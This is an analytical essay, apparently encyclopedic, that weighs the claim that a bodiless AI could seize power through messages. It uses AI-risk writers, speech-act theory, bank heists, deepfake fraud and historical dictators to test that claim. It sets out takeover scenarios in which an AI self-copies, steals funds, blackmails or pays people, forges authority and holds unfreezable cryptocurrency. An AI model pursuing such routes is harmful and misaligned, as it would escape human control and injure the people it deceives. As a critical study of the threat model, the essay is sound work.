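# Power through command and communication rather than bodily action

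## What is the argument that power works through words?

Power is the ability to bring about what one wants, and in states and large companies people exercise it mostly through others. A prime minister can order an air strike without flying the aircraft, and a fund manager can buy a mining company without doing any mining. Each sends a message, and pilots, lawyers, bank clerks and miners do the rest. Several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a disembodied AI, meaning a system that acts only by sending and receiving data and has no robot body, could have power in the same way. They are answering people who doubt that software on a server could do much in the physical world.

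Research on how chief executives spend their days supports the starting observation. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, 2020) used daily phone calls to executives or their assistants to compile week-long diaries for 1,114 heads of manufacturing firms in six countries. The average executive spent 70% of working time interacting with others, in meetings, on plant visits, or by phone, video and email. The other 30% went to travel, preparation and other support for those interactions. Interacting includes listening, so executives spent at most 70% of their time telling others what to do, but the diaries show almost no time when they could have been doing physical work of their own.

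### The premises and who has stated them

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The most powerful people act by sending messages.
2. Those messages can travel through digital channels.
3. An AI can compose and send them.
4. So the lack of a body does not bar an AI from power.

The third premise needs little defence now that AI agents write and send messages in ordinary office work. The second is weaker than it looks. Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard tracked 27 chief executives of very large companies for three months and found that they spent 61% of their work time in face-to-face meetings. Zillman and Murray (2018), reporting the study for *Fortune*, quote its warning to executives who had taken up videoconferencing that "at its core their job is a face-to-face one." The figure shows how executives chose to work in the 2010s, but not how much of that work would have failed by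 email.

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the argument its best-known form in his book *The Precipice*, in a passage that Nautilus reprinted as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). Ord calls it a "major misconception" that an AI would need robots to seize control. Without them it could produce only words, pictures and sounds, but he writes that these are "exactly what is needed to take control." His evidence is that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan used words to convince millions of others to win physical contests for them. In his scenario, the AI copies itself onto insecure computers around the world, hijacks millions more, steals money through them, and recruits people with blackmail, propaganda or pay. Ord notes that human criminals have already done all of this over the internet. He says these steps would make the AI about as powerful as a well-resourced criminal underworld.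 He then lists ways it might go on to gain world power, such as manipulating the leaders of major states, but the criminal precedents don't support this further step.

Scott Alexander had made a similar case in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). He treated Hitler's oratory as a lower bound on the harm a superhuman persuader could do. His financial example was Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous designer of Bitcoin, who became a multibillionaire after posting the design to an internet forum. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, made the point at a conference in May 2023. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton said AIs that cannot pull levers can get people to pull them, and that a skilled manipulator "can invade a building in Washington without ever going there". He was apparently alluding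 to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines a system with roughly human abilities that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Drawing on cost estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, a number equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He asks readers to picture a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation through the internet alone, and suggests that anyone who would worry about them should worry about disembodied AIs too. Unlike Ord's dictators, who were single leaders with many followers, Karnofsky's AIs would supply their own workforce and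 need human allies mainly for things such as renting property and servers. His argument therefore depends less on charm and more on his assumption that the copies would all coordinate against humanity.

More recent statements of the argument are shorter. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that an AI could get help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or just asking people, and compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls the lack of a body the "best possible counterargument" to the fear that very capable AIs could take over the world in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He replies in two sentences and a footnote. The sentences argue that AIs could commandeer or build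 robots, and that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. The footnote adds that AIs could manipulate large numbers of humans or "simply pay" them.

Karnofsky, Amodei, and Yudkowsky and Soares all mention robots, but that is a separate argument from the one about words, because a system that controls machines directly doesn't need people to obey it. Its power depends on how many capable machines exist and who can switch them off.

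### Hawking's cat

The fullest public exchange on the question took place in 2016 and 2017. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a talk in Zagreb against the picture of AI risk in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and published the text under the same title (2016) on his site Idle Words. He imagined Stephen Hawking, a physicist whom illness had left almost wholly paralysed, trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking can model the cat's behaviour and think up ways to persuade it, but if the cat does not want to go in, his far greater intelligence does not help him. Cegłowski expected listeners to object that he was exploiting a disability, and answered that a new AI, sitting on a server, would be in the same position: "It would have to talk to people to get what it wants."

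Cegłowski thought a second case was stronger. Einstein, whom he describes as burly and muscular, could grab the cat. But he would be using brute force, not intelligence, and the cat could put up a good fight. So even an AI with a body might struggle to make people do what it wants. Two further examples extend the point to groups. Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out the emus that were troubling farmers in the 1930s. The castaways in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* could not build a boat despite having a brilliant professor among them, because know-how is spread across a civilisation rather than held by one person.

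The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* in January 2017. MIRI answered the example of Hawking's cat by arguing that "in the modern economy, an internet connection is enough." Nobody needs a body to trade shares, open an email account, email subordinates, hire freelancers or permanent staff, make a phone call or rent computing power. An AI that wanted a cat in a carrier could hire someone through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for errands, "like anyone else." MIRI noted that patient training with rewards would get Einstein's cat into the carrier without force. Its main point was that humans, unlike cats, cooperate and act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so a speech or text channel is enough to persuade, hire or blackmail them. MIRI answered the emu example by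 arguing that repeated encounters favour the more adaptive side, much as people went from fighting rats with clubs to using traps and poison. It answered the castaway example with a server rack full of Einsteins who share every new skill at once and start with all of humanity's accumulated knowledge.

The reply is right about the cat, since Hawking is helpless in the example only because nobody else is in the house. It is less conclusive about people, because someone who can follow a chain of reasoning can also ask who is writing, why the job needs doing and whether to tell the police. The TaskRabbit errand is also about as easy a case as one could choose, because it is cheap, lawful, over in an hour and requires no secrecy. Another item on the list, emailing subordinates, assumes that the AI already has subordinates, and getting them is harder than sending the email.

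### What the word "power" covers

The argument draws on several ways of getting someone to act. A command is a message that tells someone to act, and its sender expects compliance because of who is sending it. Commands normally rest on authority, a recognised right to give them within some range of matters. A ship's captain, for example, may tell the crew when to drop anchor but not how to vote. Legitimacy is the belief among those expected to obey that the person commanding them is entitled to do so. Coercion gets someone to act by credibly threatening harm or loss, and persuasion by changing what they believe or want. Payment does so by offering a reward. Athenarium's *The rule of three* sets out the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's distinction between this "compensatory" power and "condign" power, which threatens punishment.

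These distinctions expose a gap in Ord's wording. He writes that his conclusion holds so long as an AI can "entice or coerce people to do its physical bidding". That covers pay, persuasion and threats, but leaves out authority, which is why people in a brigade or a tax office ordinarily follow orders.

Theorists also disagree about whether power needs an opponent. The sociologist Max Weber, whom Athenarium quotes, defined it as the probability that someone can carry out his will "despite resistance." The political theorist Steven Lukes rejected the idea that power appears only in open conflict. He suggests, in a passage that Fair Start Movement (2023) reproduces, that the supreme exercise of power may be to give other people the desires one wants them to have. An AI that talked a million users into a harmless new habit would have shown power in Lukes's sense but very little in Weber's. Weber's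 sense matters for a takeover because people would resist one.

In *Three Notions of “Power”*, AI safety researcher John Wentworth distinguishes three things called power. The first is dominance, such as that of Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424. Foreign envoys made a show of submission to him and brought gifts, but they often went home with gifts worth more, so his dominance did not get him good terms of trade. The second is bargaining power, the ability to get things from others by exchange, which in practice mostly means money. Kevin Systrom presumably had plenty of it after Facebook bought Instagram, the company he co-founded, for a billion dollars in 2012, but with only 13 employees he had far less dominance than an emperor. The third is actually getting what you want. In 1774 the English dairy farmer Benjamin Jesty protected his wife and children from smallpox by infecting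 them with the milder cowpox, two decades before Edward Jenner made the technique famous. Louis XV of France died of smallpox that same year, despite his authority and wealth. Wentworth concludes that "not everything can be outsourced". Nobody could sell Louis the remedy because hardly anybody could tell it from the many fakes.

The argument shifts between these three senses of power. Ord's dictators illustrate dominance. MIRI's freelancers and share trades illustrate bargaining power, as does Nakamoto's fortune. The feared outcome, an AI that imposes its will on humanity, involves power in the sense of getting what one wants against opposition. Evidence of power in one sense does not establish power in another without further argument. For example, software's ability to hire a courier is little evidence that soldiers would follow it.

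The slide does not always support the argument, either. Jesty's advantage was knowledge, and a very capable AI might also be strongest in knowledge, with no need to dominate anyone. Wentworth expects advanced AIs to rely little on dominance, which he sees as a crude evolved way to avoid harmful fights. A commenter on the same essay thinks the reverse is true, because dominance underlies defence, law and taxes, and its most important element is the ability to make credible threats. If the commenter is right, bargaining power lasts only as long as someone who can use force protects the bargains.

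### Necessary, sufficient, and the premise nobody states

The claim that power works through words can mean that words are necessary for power or that they are sufficient. In the first reading, nobody comes to run a state or a large company without communicating, because one person can physically do very little and must get many others to act. In the second, anyone who can send good enough messages can gain great power. The diaries and the dictators support the first reading, but the alarming conclusion about AI needs something close to the second, which does not follow from the first. Almost everybody sends messages, but hardly anybody is powerful. A brigade moves if its general writes "move the brigade to the river tonight", but not if a passer-by writes the same words. Ord's phrase "exactly what is needed" fits either reading, which may be part of its appeal.

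Even the modest conclusion in the fourth step, that lacking a body is no bar to power, needs more than the first three premises. The powerful people in the examples all had bodies, which may have been part of why others went along. They could meet their followers, and a partner who felt cheated could find them and sue. Amodei's remark about people who act for others they have never met shows that meeting is often unnecessary, but not that people would do the same for a sender they could never meet.

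The argument assumes that the recipient is ready to comply. Ord puts this assumption in a conditional clause and Amodei puts it in a footnote, but most of the difficulty is in getting people to comply, and it varies with the request. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a language model that, without trying, drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. Those people believed something false about a pleasant evening out, and nobody had asked them to take a risk or keep a secret.

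In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (May 2023), the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee rejected the missing premise. He allowed that an AI might trick gullible people into sending it money, but argued that to take over the world it would need co-conspirators who would work for months or years and hide what they were doing from friends and family. He argued that people trust old friends over strangers, and that talking in person tends to persuade better than calls or emails. Lee offers no measurements to support these claims, and his standard may be too high, since helpers who see only a fragment of a plan do not have to be loyal to it. The Manhattan Project, his own example, kept most of its workers ignorant of what they were building, and they still complied, though they were working for wages, in wartime, and for an employer they recognised.

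That project began with a letter to President Roosevelt. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had seen in 1939 that a fission bomb was possible, drafted it and got Einstein to sign it. According to Lee, the resulting effort employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars. When the first bombs were ready in 1945, President Truman decided how to use them, and Szilard had no part in the decision.

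## How does an order, a contract or a payment get something physical done?

A great many orders, contracts and payments came between Szilard's letter and the first bombs. Each one got something done only because the person who received it treated it as a reason to act. Whether people do so depends less on the wording of a message than on who sent it, what form it took, and whether the recipient can check it.

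### When saying something does it

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), drew attention to sentences that carry out an action rather than describe one. He called them performatives. A person who says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" while smashing a bottle against the stem is not reporting that a ship is getting a name. Saying the words is the naming. The same goes for a spoken bet, or a line in a will that leaves a watch to a brother. Such sentences are neither true nor false, but they can fail, and Austin set out six conditions for success:

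1. People accept a procedure in which certain words have a certain effect.
2. The people and the circumstances are right for that procedure.
3. Everyone taking part carries it out correctly.
4. They carry it out completely.
5. They have the thoughts, feelings or intentions that the procedure calls for.
6. They act accordingly afterwards.

If any of the first four conditions fails, the act does not take place, which Austin called a misfire. If a purser conducts a wedding in place of the captain, the couple is not married, and if no one accepts an offered bet, no bet has been made. If only the fifth or sixth condition fails, the act takes place but is hollow, which Austin called an abuse. Someone who promises to repay a loan without intending to has still made a promise.

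The second condition explains why the same words bind when a judge says them but not when a stranger does. When a judge says "I sentence you to five years in prison" at the end of a trial, guards, a driver and a prison governor have work to do. If a visitor in the public gallery calls out the same words, nobody goes to prison. Austin notes that when a cricket umpire says "out", the batsman is out, even if the umpire is mistaken. Orders also require authority. Austin imagines one castaway on a desert island telling another to pick up wood, and the other replying, "I don't take orders from you". The first castaway lacks the authority that a captain would have on a ship.

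Austin adds that someone normally has to hear a promise and understand it as one, and that the law takes special precautions to ensure this when officials serve a writ. The word "go" on its own may be an order or only advice, and the listener need not treat it as an order unless the situation makes clear that it is one.

For an AI, the second condition is a bigger obstacle than the fifth. Austin rejects the idea that a promise is the outward sign of an inward act, because that would give every cheat an excuse. On his account, a promise from a system with no intentions could still be valid if people accepted the system as something that can promise. But courts and armies have no accepted procedure by which an AI sentences a defendant or commands a brigade in its own name. It would have to issue the sentence or order in the name of someone who qualifies, either with that person's permission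 or by forgery.

The American philosopher John Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, built on the work of Austin, his teacher, to explain institutions such as money and government. A knife cuts because of its physical structure, but a twenty-euro note buys lunch only because people collectively accept it as money. Searle calls the second kind of function a status function, with the general form "X counts as Y in C", where C is a context. The rule can apply to its own results. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering certain sentences counts as making a promise, and certain promises count as contracts.

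Statuses carry rights, duties, permissions and authority, which Searle calls deontic powers. People who recognise a duty have a reason to act that does not depend on what they feel like doing. In Searle's example, he has promised to give a morning lecture, so he has a reason to turn up even if he would rather stay in bed or go to a museum. A prison guard who recognises a duty to carry out a judge's sentence has the same kind of reason, so the judge does not have to convince the guard that the defendant did it, or even know the guard's name.

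Searle also distinguishes orders from declarations. An order is an attempt to get someone else to change the world. A declaration makes something so by representing it as so, as when the chair adjourns a meeting by saying it is adjourned. A declaration directly changes an institutional fact, such as who owns a house, but someone still has to hand over the keys. A status such as ownership lasts only while people keep treating it as real. People can also create a status informally, as when colleagues make Sally the boss by putting off every decision until she arrives.

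Frank Hindriks argued in *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* (2013) that Searle overestimates the role of language in institutions. If Hindriks is right, skill with words may be less useful for gaining authority than Searle's theory implies.

### A brigade, a warehouse and a bank balance

Orders, contracts and payments get physical work done through chains of people, and every link in a chain needs five things. The message has to arrive. The recipient needs a way to check that it comes from its named sender (authentication), the means to carry out the request, and a motive to comply. Finally, someone has to check the result, or the sender will not know what to send next.

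Suppose a general wants a brigade at a river crossing by dawn. The general's staff write the order and send it over a military network, where jamming or a broken radio can stop it. Officers at brigade headquarters recognise the order's format and codes, and may call back if it surprises them. They split it into tasks for the battalions, which divide the work among their companies, and so on down to the platoon leaders, who tell vehicle crews when to start their engines. Orders are easier to authenticate further down the chain, because a crew knows its platoon leader by sight. But the means to carry them out become harder to supply, since the crews need fuel, working vehicles and a road that can bear the weight. Duty, habit and fear of punishment motivate the crews to comply. Position reports then go back up the chain.

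At each of the five levels below the general, people can misread the order, lack the means, drag their feet or pursue aims of their own. The gap between what a commander ordered and what the people below did is called delegation loss. If each level does its part faithfully 90% of the time, and lapses at one level are independent of lapses at another, the order survives intact with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 59%. At 99% per level the figure is 95%. Reporting and inspection raise the odds by catching lapses while there is still time to correct them:

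| Share of lapses that inspectors catch and correct at each level | Resulting reliability of each level | Chance that the order survives five levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 59% |
| Half | 95% | 77% |
| 80% | 98% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% |

The calculation is a considerable simplification, because lapses often have a common cause, such as a fuel shortage that stops every company at once. Subordinates also work around problems. A platoon leader who finds the bridge down and uses a ford has departed from the order but done what the general wanted. Reports are less reliable when they come up through the people whose work they describe. If each of the five levels also passes reports on faithfully 90% of the time, the chance that the order gets through and the general receives an accurate account of it is only 35%. Commanders therefore want evidence that bypasses the chain, such as aerial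 photographs or what they see on a visit. A disembodied AI could not visit, but it could read vehicle trackers and satellite images directly.

A contract can bring in an existing chain of command. A retailer that wants a warehouse emails drawings and a price to a construction firm. Like Austin's bet, the offer has no effect until the other side accepts it. The firm first checks that the retailer exists and that whoever signed for it had the right to. After accepting, the firm gives orders to its site managers and places contracts for steel, cranes and concrete. Each supplier checks its customer in turn, and each needs workers and materials as well as a signature. The main motive throughout is payment, usually in stages, and either side can go to court if the other defaults. The retailer releases the next instalment only after a surveyor has inspected the site in person and certified that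 the foundations are finished.

The retailer never has to persuade a bricklayer. This partly answers the objection that an AI has no subordinates to email, because a client with money can hire a firm that has them. The AI would still need someone to sign on its behalf, and it would depend on the surveyor's honesty or on cameras.

In a bank transfer, the payer sends an instruction, their bank checks their credentials and balance, and the banks at either end adjust their records, often with correspondent banks passing the payment between them. As Searle points out, no drawer in the bank holds a customer's money. The bank keeps a record, and the transfer changes that record. Software can do all of this in seconds, so a transfer seems to need hardly anyone. The physical part comes at the end, when a cashier counts out notes or a seller hands over goods because a balance has gone up.

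### The Bangladesh Bank theft

A theft from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 tested every link in a payment chain. The thieves had first prepared accounts to receive the money. In May 2015, according to the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ, 2020), someone opened four accounts in dollars at the Jupiter Street branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in Manila and left them dormant. The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* reports testimony by a lawyer for RCBC that all the names on the accounts were false.

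On 4 February 2016 the hackers used Bangladesh Bank's systems to send 35 payment instructions, worth $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept an account for international settlements. The messages went over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other such instructions. Fortune (2016) reported that the New York Fed at first rejected them because they lacked the names of correspondent banks. In Austin's terms, the thieves had not carried out the procedure correctly. They fixed the format and sent all 35 again the same day. SWIFT had authenticated the requests, but this established only that they came from Bangladesh Bank's systems, not who was using those systems.

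The Fed still turned down 30 of the requests and approved five, for a total of $101 million. One of the five, for $20 million, went to Pan Asia Banking Corporation in Sri Lanka, which spotted a spelling mistake in the beneficiary's name and alerted the authorities in Bangladesh, according to the magazine Financial Advisor. The money went back. All the requests, worth $951 million, had passed authentication, and other checks then stopped more than 90% of that money.

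The other $81 million reached Manila, and weekends and a holiday slowed the response. Bangladesh Bank had few staff at work over its Friday and Saturday weekend, and a printer fault helped hide the fraud for two days. When the bank found out, it sent stop orders over SWIFT to six banks along the route, Financial Advisor reported. By then it was the weekend in New York, and Monday was a bank holiday in the Philippines, so messages to both places went unanswered, according to ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist*.

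Someone had already withdrawn $22.7 million on Friday afternoon. When RCBC reopened on Tuesday, its settlements department had a warning from Bangladesh Bank by 9.15 am but did not email the branch until 10.59. Between 10.24 and 11.35, the branch processed withdrawals of another $58.15 million, according to documents that Fortune (2016) described. More than 70% of the loss was therefore withdrawn after RCBC had received the warning.

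The thieves needed people and places for this last step because RCBC could still freeze the money until it was withdrawn as cash. They needed a branch that would pay out, then casinos and junket operators, who bring in gamblers and handle their money. Philippine anti-money-laundering law did not cover casinos at the time, and strict bank secrecy hampered a Senate inquiry, Fortune (2016) reported in March. Most of the money vanished, though one witness, who denied any involvement, told the inquiry he would return $4.63 million in cash. In November 2026, more than ten years after the theft, the deadline for the Bangladeshi investigators' report was extended for the hundredth time, the news site bdnews24 (2026) reported.

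### Forging the boss

The Bangladesh thieves had to break into a central bank's computers, but other fraudsters imitate a person the victim already obeys. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of the email that came first, but the call removed the doubt, and the employee sent about $25 million in 15 transfers. The fraud came to light when the employee checked with head office. The employee had tried to authenticate the request by seeing and hearing the boss, which was a good test until people could fake it.

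The more common version needs only email. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or a supplier, often from a hijacked account, and asks for a payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center puts losses from it at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud at $8.6 billion. Most of the money went by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop. The FBI's report for that year was its first with a section on AI. It counted 22,364 complaints of AI-enabled fraud of all kinds, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The average loss was about $40,000 per complaint.

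The complaint figures show that people send large sums on orders their superiors never gave. They don't measure how often forged instructions succeed, because complaints mostly record frauds that worked. But these frauds only required the victims to send money before anyone checked. Someone who forged a general's orders to a brigade would have to get past the same checks every day of the operation, while the real general was also giving orders.

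### Who keeps the ledger

Even the rightful owner of a balance may be unable to use it, because a balance is a promise by whoever keeps the ledger, and the keeper can refuse to honour it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which it held as deposits and securities in their financial systems. Russia still owned the assets and could prove that its instructions were genuine, but the institutions that kept the records stopped carrying them out. If a nuclear-armed state could not move its own money, an AI is unlikely to be able to move its money once its bank becomes suspicious.

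Cryptocurrency removes part of this dependence. The holder of a bitcoin controls it with a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers. Many computers keep copies of the ledger, called a blockchain, under shared rules, and no bank can refuse a valid payment. By contrast, a company issues a stablecoin, promises to redeem it for dollars, and can block any wallet that holds it.

An October 2026 theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, involved both kinds. An attacker moved about $6.36 billion out of the exchange's wallets on ten blockchains, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026). Most of it went in about 20 minutes. Binance found no evidence that a private key had leaked. Martin's *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (2026) reported that the exchange's early findings pointed to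 an engineer's compromised laptop, through which the attacker had submitted unauthorised withdrawals. Richard Teng, the exchange's co-chief executive, explained in Reuters' *Hackers steal $6.3bn from Binance in record heist blamed on North Korea* (2026) that the hackers had manipulated the approval system so that their transfers avoided the normal controls. As in Bangladesh, the thieves could send instructions to the ledger from inside the victim's own systems, so they did not need to break it.

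The stablecoin company Tether froze $971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle froze $823 million of its own three minutes later (Novaknown, *Binance's $6.36bn Hack*, 2026). The total frozen later passed $2.7 billion (Sinkewicz, *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto*, 2026). But TRM Labs found that the attacker still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. That was 38% of what was stolen, whereas the Bangladesh thieves got away with about 9% of what they had tried to take. The FBI asked the industry to block transactions from the thieves' addresses, but several platforms answered that they were decentralised and could not stop anyone from making transactions (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026).

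An AI could hold such coins with only a key, whatever the law said about who may open an account, and could pay anyone willing to take them, including some freelancers and server companies. Most builders and landlords want ordinary money, and converting a large sum involves other people. The Binance thieves automated the early stages of laundering. The tracing firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, with the funds moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Its co-founder Tom Robinson thought this was probably done by programmed software under human oversight, not by an AI agent. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security company DTEX, told Greig that the group behind the theft usually hands stolen coins straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that the coins will be frozen.

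## Did conquerors and dictators rule by words rather than strength?

In the passage that Nautilus reprinted, Ord claims that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won absolute control "by using words". Such control is much harder to win than the cooperation that the thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank and Binance needed, because a ruler needs people to obey for years rather than a few days, and those people know whom they are serving. All three men used words, but each also had other means of getting people to act.

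### Companions, party posts and stormtroopers

Genghis Khan began with almost nobody to command. Rivals poisoned his father, a minor Mongol chief, when he was about nine, and the father's followers abandoned the family. Most of what historians know about his rise comes from *The Secret History of the Mongols*, a chronicle that his dynasty's court produced in the decades after his death in 1227, and which probably flatters him. In the chronicle, he builds a following through personal oaths. He swears brotherhood with another young chief, Jamukha, and men known as nökörs, or companions, leave their own clans to serve him. He also tried persuasion in 1203, after his former patron Ong Khan had turned on him, by sending messengers with long reproaches. According to the chronicle, the old khan was so ashamed that he cut his finger and sent back the blood as a pledge. But Ong Khan's son rejected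 the appeal, and Genghis Khan surprised their camp and defeated them after three days of fighting.

Genghis Khan rewarded followers methodically. Before a campaign in 1202 he forbade his men to stop for plunder during battle, so that he could share it out afterwards. When an assembly of chiefs proclaimed him ruler of the steppe in 1206, he named 95 commanders of a thousand, many of them old companions. He also built up a guard of 10,000 that included the commanders' sons, who served as hostages. He took an arrow in the neck in one of his early battles and was still on campaign when he died in his sixties. By then he could also wage war at a great distance. From 1217 Muqali, a general who had served him for about twenty years, ran the fighting in northern China while Genghis went west.

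Stalin made few memorable speeches as he rose to power. He spoke Russian with a strong Georgian accent, and a childhood injury had left him with a stiff left arm. In April 1922 he became General Secretary of the Communist Party, a job his colleagues thought of as paperwork. The secretariat assigned officials to posts across the country. Provincial secretaries who owed Stalin their jobs had a large say in who went to party congresses, the congresses elected the Central Committee, and the Central Committee kept Stalin in office. The historian Robert Daniels called this a "circular flow of power". Trotsky, a far better orator who had built the Red Army, had no comparable control over appointments. Stalin's majority expelled him from the party in 1927 and from the country in 1929.

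Later Stalin ruled by terror as well. The political police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, working from quotas and lists he approved. He never had to be present, and during long summer stays on the Black Sea he governed by letter and coded telegram. This is good evidence that a ruler can do enormous physical harm through written orders. But the officials who received them held posts he could take away, and they knew what happened to those who ignored him.

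Hitler is the best example of power through words, and the one that researchers have measured. He first tried to take power by force, in the Munich putsch of November 1923, which ended when the police opened fire. While in prison for it, he told a party fundraiser that outvoting his opponents might take longer than outshooting them, but that their own constitution would then guarantee the result. The authorities evidently believed his oratory was powerful, because Bavaria banned him from public speaking from March 1925 to March 1927, and many other regional governments also banned him.

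Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, counted 455 public appearances by Hitler between the end of the Bavarian ban on his speaking and the election of March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. They compared changes in the Nazi vote in places within about ten kilometres of an appearance with changes in similar places he had not visited. Most differences were within one percentage point of the eligible electorate, and hardly any were distinguishable from zero. The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. President Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days, and Hitler hired an aircraft to make 21 appearances across the country. He lost, but he won over two million more votes than in the first round, and Selb and Munzert think the appearances produced some of the gain.

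Selb and Munzert's largest estimate for any election was a 2.4-point fall in turnout in the places Hitler visited before the 1930 election. The fall hurt the Communists and left the Nazi vote unchanged. They link it to the violence that accompanied Nazi events and frightened opponents away from the polls.

The method measures how much one more visit by Hitler added to a campaign that local Nazis were already running. It cannot measure what his speeches did for the activists who ran that campaign, or for the small Munich party that he had come to lead through his speaking ten years earlier. Its results still count heavily against the idea that he won over the nation by speaking. His party won less than 3% of the vote in May 1928, after he had been speaking freely for more than a year, and more than 37% in July 1932. He was presumably no less eloquent in 1928, but by 1932 unemployment had risen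 to nearly six million.

Marches seem to have done more for the Nazis than speeches. In *Going Viral*, Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues (2025) used results from 622 voting precincts to study two Nazi marches through Hamburg in April 1932, which had 13,000 participants in total. Along the route, the Nazi vote rose by almost two percentage points more than in the least exposed areas. Support then spread to districts with close social ties to the route. In precincts where the party was weak, the marches put voters off.

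The Nazi party never won a majority in a free election, and it lost votes in November 1932. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 because a few conservative advisers persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him. The appointment gave the Nazis control of the police. In Prussia, the largest state, Hermann Göring enrolled about 50,000 auxiliary police, most of them from the SS and the SA, the party's paramilitary force. When parliament voted in March to let Hitler make laws without it, SA men lined the chamber. By the summer every other party was illegal.

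Control of the state also changed the effect of political broadcasts. Selb and Munzert cite research by Adena and colleagues, who found that before 1933, when the government used radio against the Nazis, people in areas with better reception were less likely to support the party. The relationship reversed soon after the Nazis took over the stations.

### Rulers who could not fight

None of the three men owed his position to physical strength, and some rulers have had almost no use of their bodies. Baldwin IV, who had leprosy, became king of Jerusalem in 1174, aged 13. By 1183 he was blind and could not use his hands or feet. He had given command of the army to his brother-in-law, Guy of Lusignan, but took it back after Guy handled a campaign badly. He then travelled in a litter with the force that marched to relieve Kerak, a castle Saladin was besieging, and Saladin withdrew. Polio paralysed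 Franklin Roosevelt's legs in 1921, but he later won four presidential elections and by 1945 was commander-in-chief of about 12 million people in uniform.

Baldwin and Roosevelt are the strongest cases for Ord's claim. Baldwin was nearly as helpless as Hawking in Cegłowski's example of the cat, yet an army moved when he told it to. These cases show that a ruler can do without bodily strength. But Baldwin had inherited his crown and Roosevelt had won elections, so both had authority that did not depend on what they said on a given day. Both also made an effort to be seen. Baldwin went with the army to Kerak when he could have stayed in bed. Roosevelt learned to stand at a lectern in steel braces, and in October 1944, amid rumours about his health, he rode through New York in an open car for hours in the rain.

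A ruler who can't get about may also be slow to discover the limits of this kind of authority. Some months after Kerak, Baldwin went to confront Guy at Ascalon and found the gates shut. Lenin fared worse after his strokes in 1922, when the Central Committee put Stalin in charge of enforcing the doctors' rules, which restricted Lenin's visitors and letters. Lenin dictated a note urging his comrades to remove Stalin as General Secretary. They heard it in May 1924, four months after his death, and kept Stalin in the post, although everyone accepted the note as genuine and no one in the party had more prestige than its founder.

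The historical record supports the claim that a person can rule without being able to walk, see or fight, but it contains no example of a stranger gaining an army by writing to it. Muqali, the provincial secretaries and the SA all knew whom they served, and each stood to gain from their leader's success.

### The talkers nobody followed

The examples of three men who used words and gained absolute power are also weak evidence for the power of words, because nearly everyone who failed to gain such power used words too. To judge what words can do, we would need to know what share of gifted speakers gained great power, and lists of dictators leave out the speakers who did not.

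Germany had about 44 million eligible voters in 1932. If, for illustration, one in a thousand could have held a crowd as well as Hitler, that would be 44,000 people, only one of whom became dictator. Even if eloquence was essential to his rise, it would not have been enough by itself. Hitler was also helped by a party, a private army, a depression, a president open to persuasion, and luck. Trotsky was eloquent and led the Red Army, but he lost to Stalin, who controlled party appointments.

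A persuader far better than any human might still achieve much more. For this reason, Scott Alexander treated Hitler's oratory as a lower bound on what persuasion can do. But it sets such a bound only if it produced his success, and the voting figures suggest that most of that success had other causes. An AI running many copies could also make thousands of attempts and need only one to succeed, though the attempts would not be independent, because one exposed failure would put everyone else on guard.

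### Berlin, 20 July 1944

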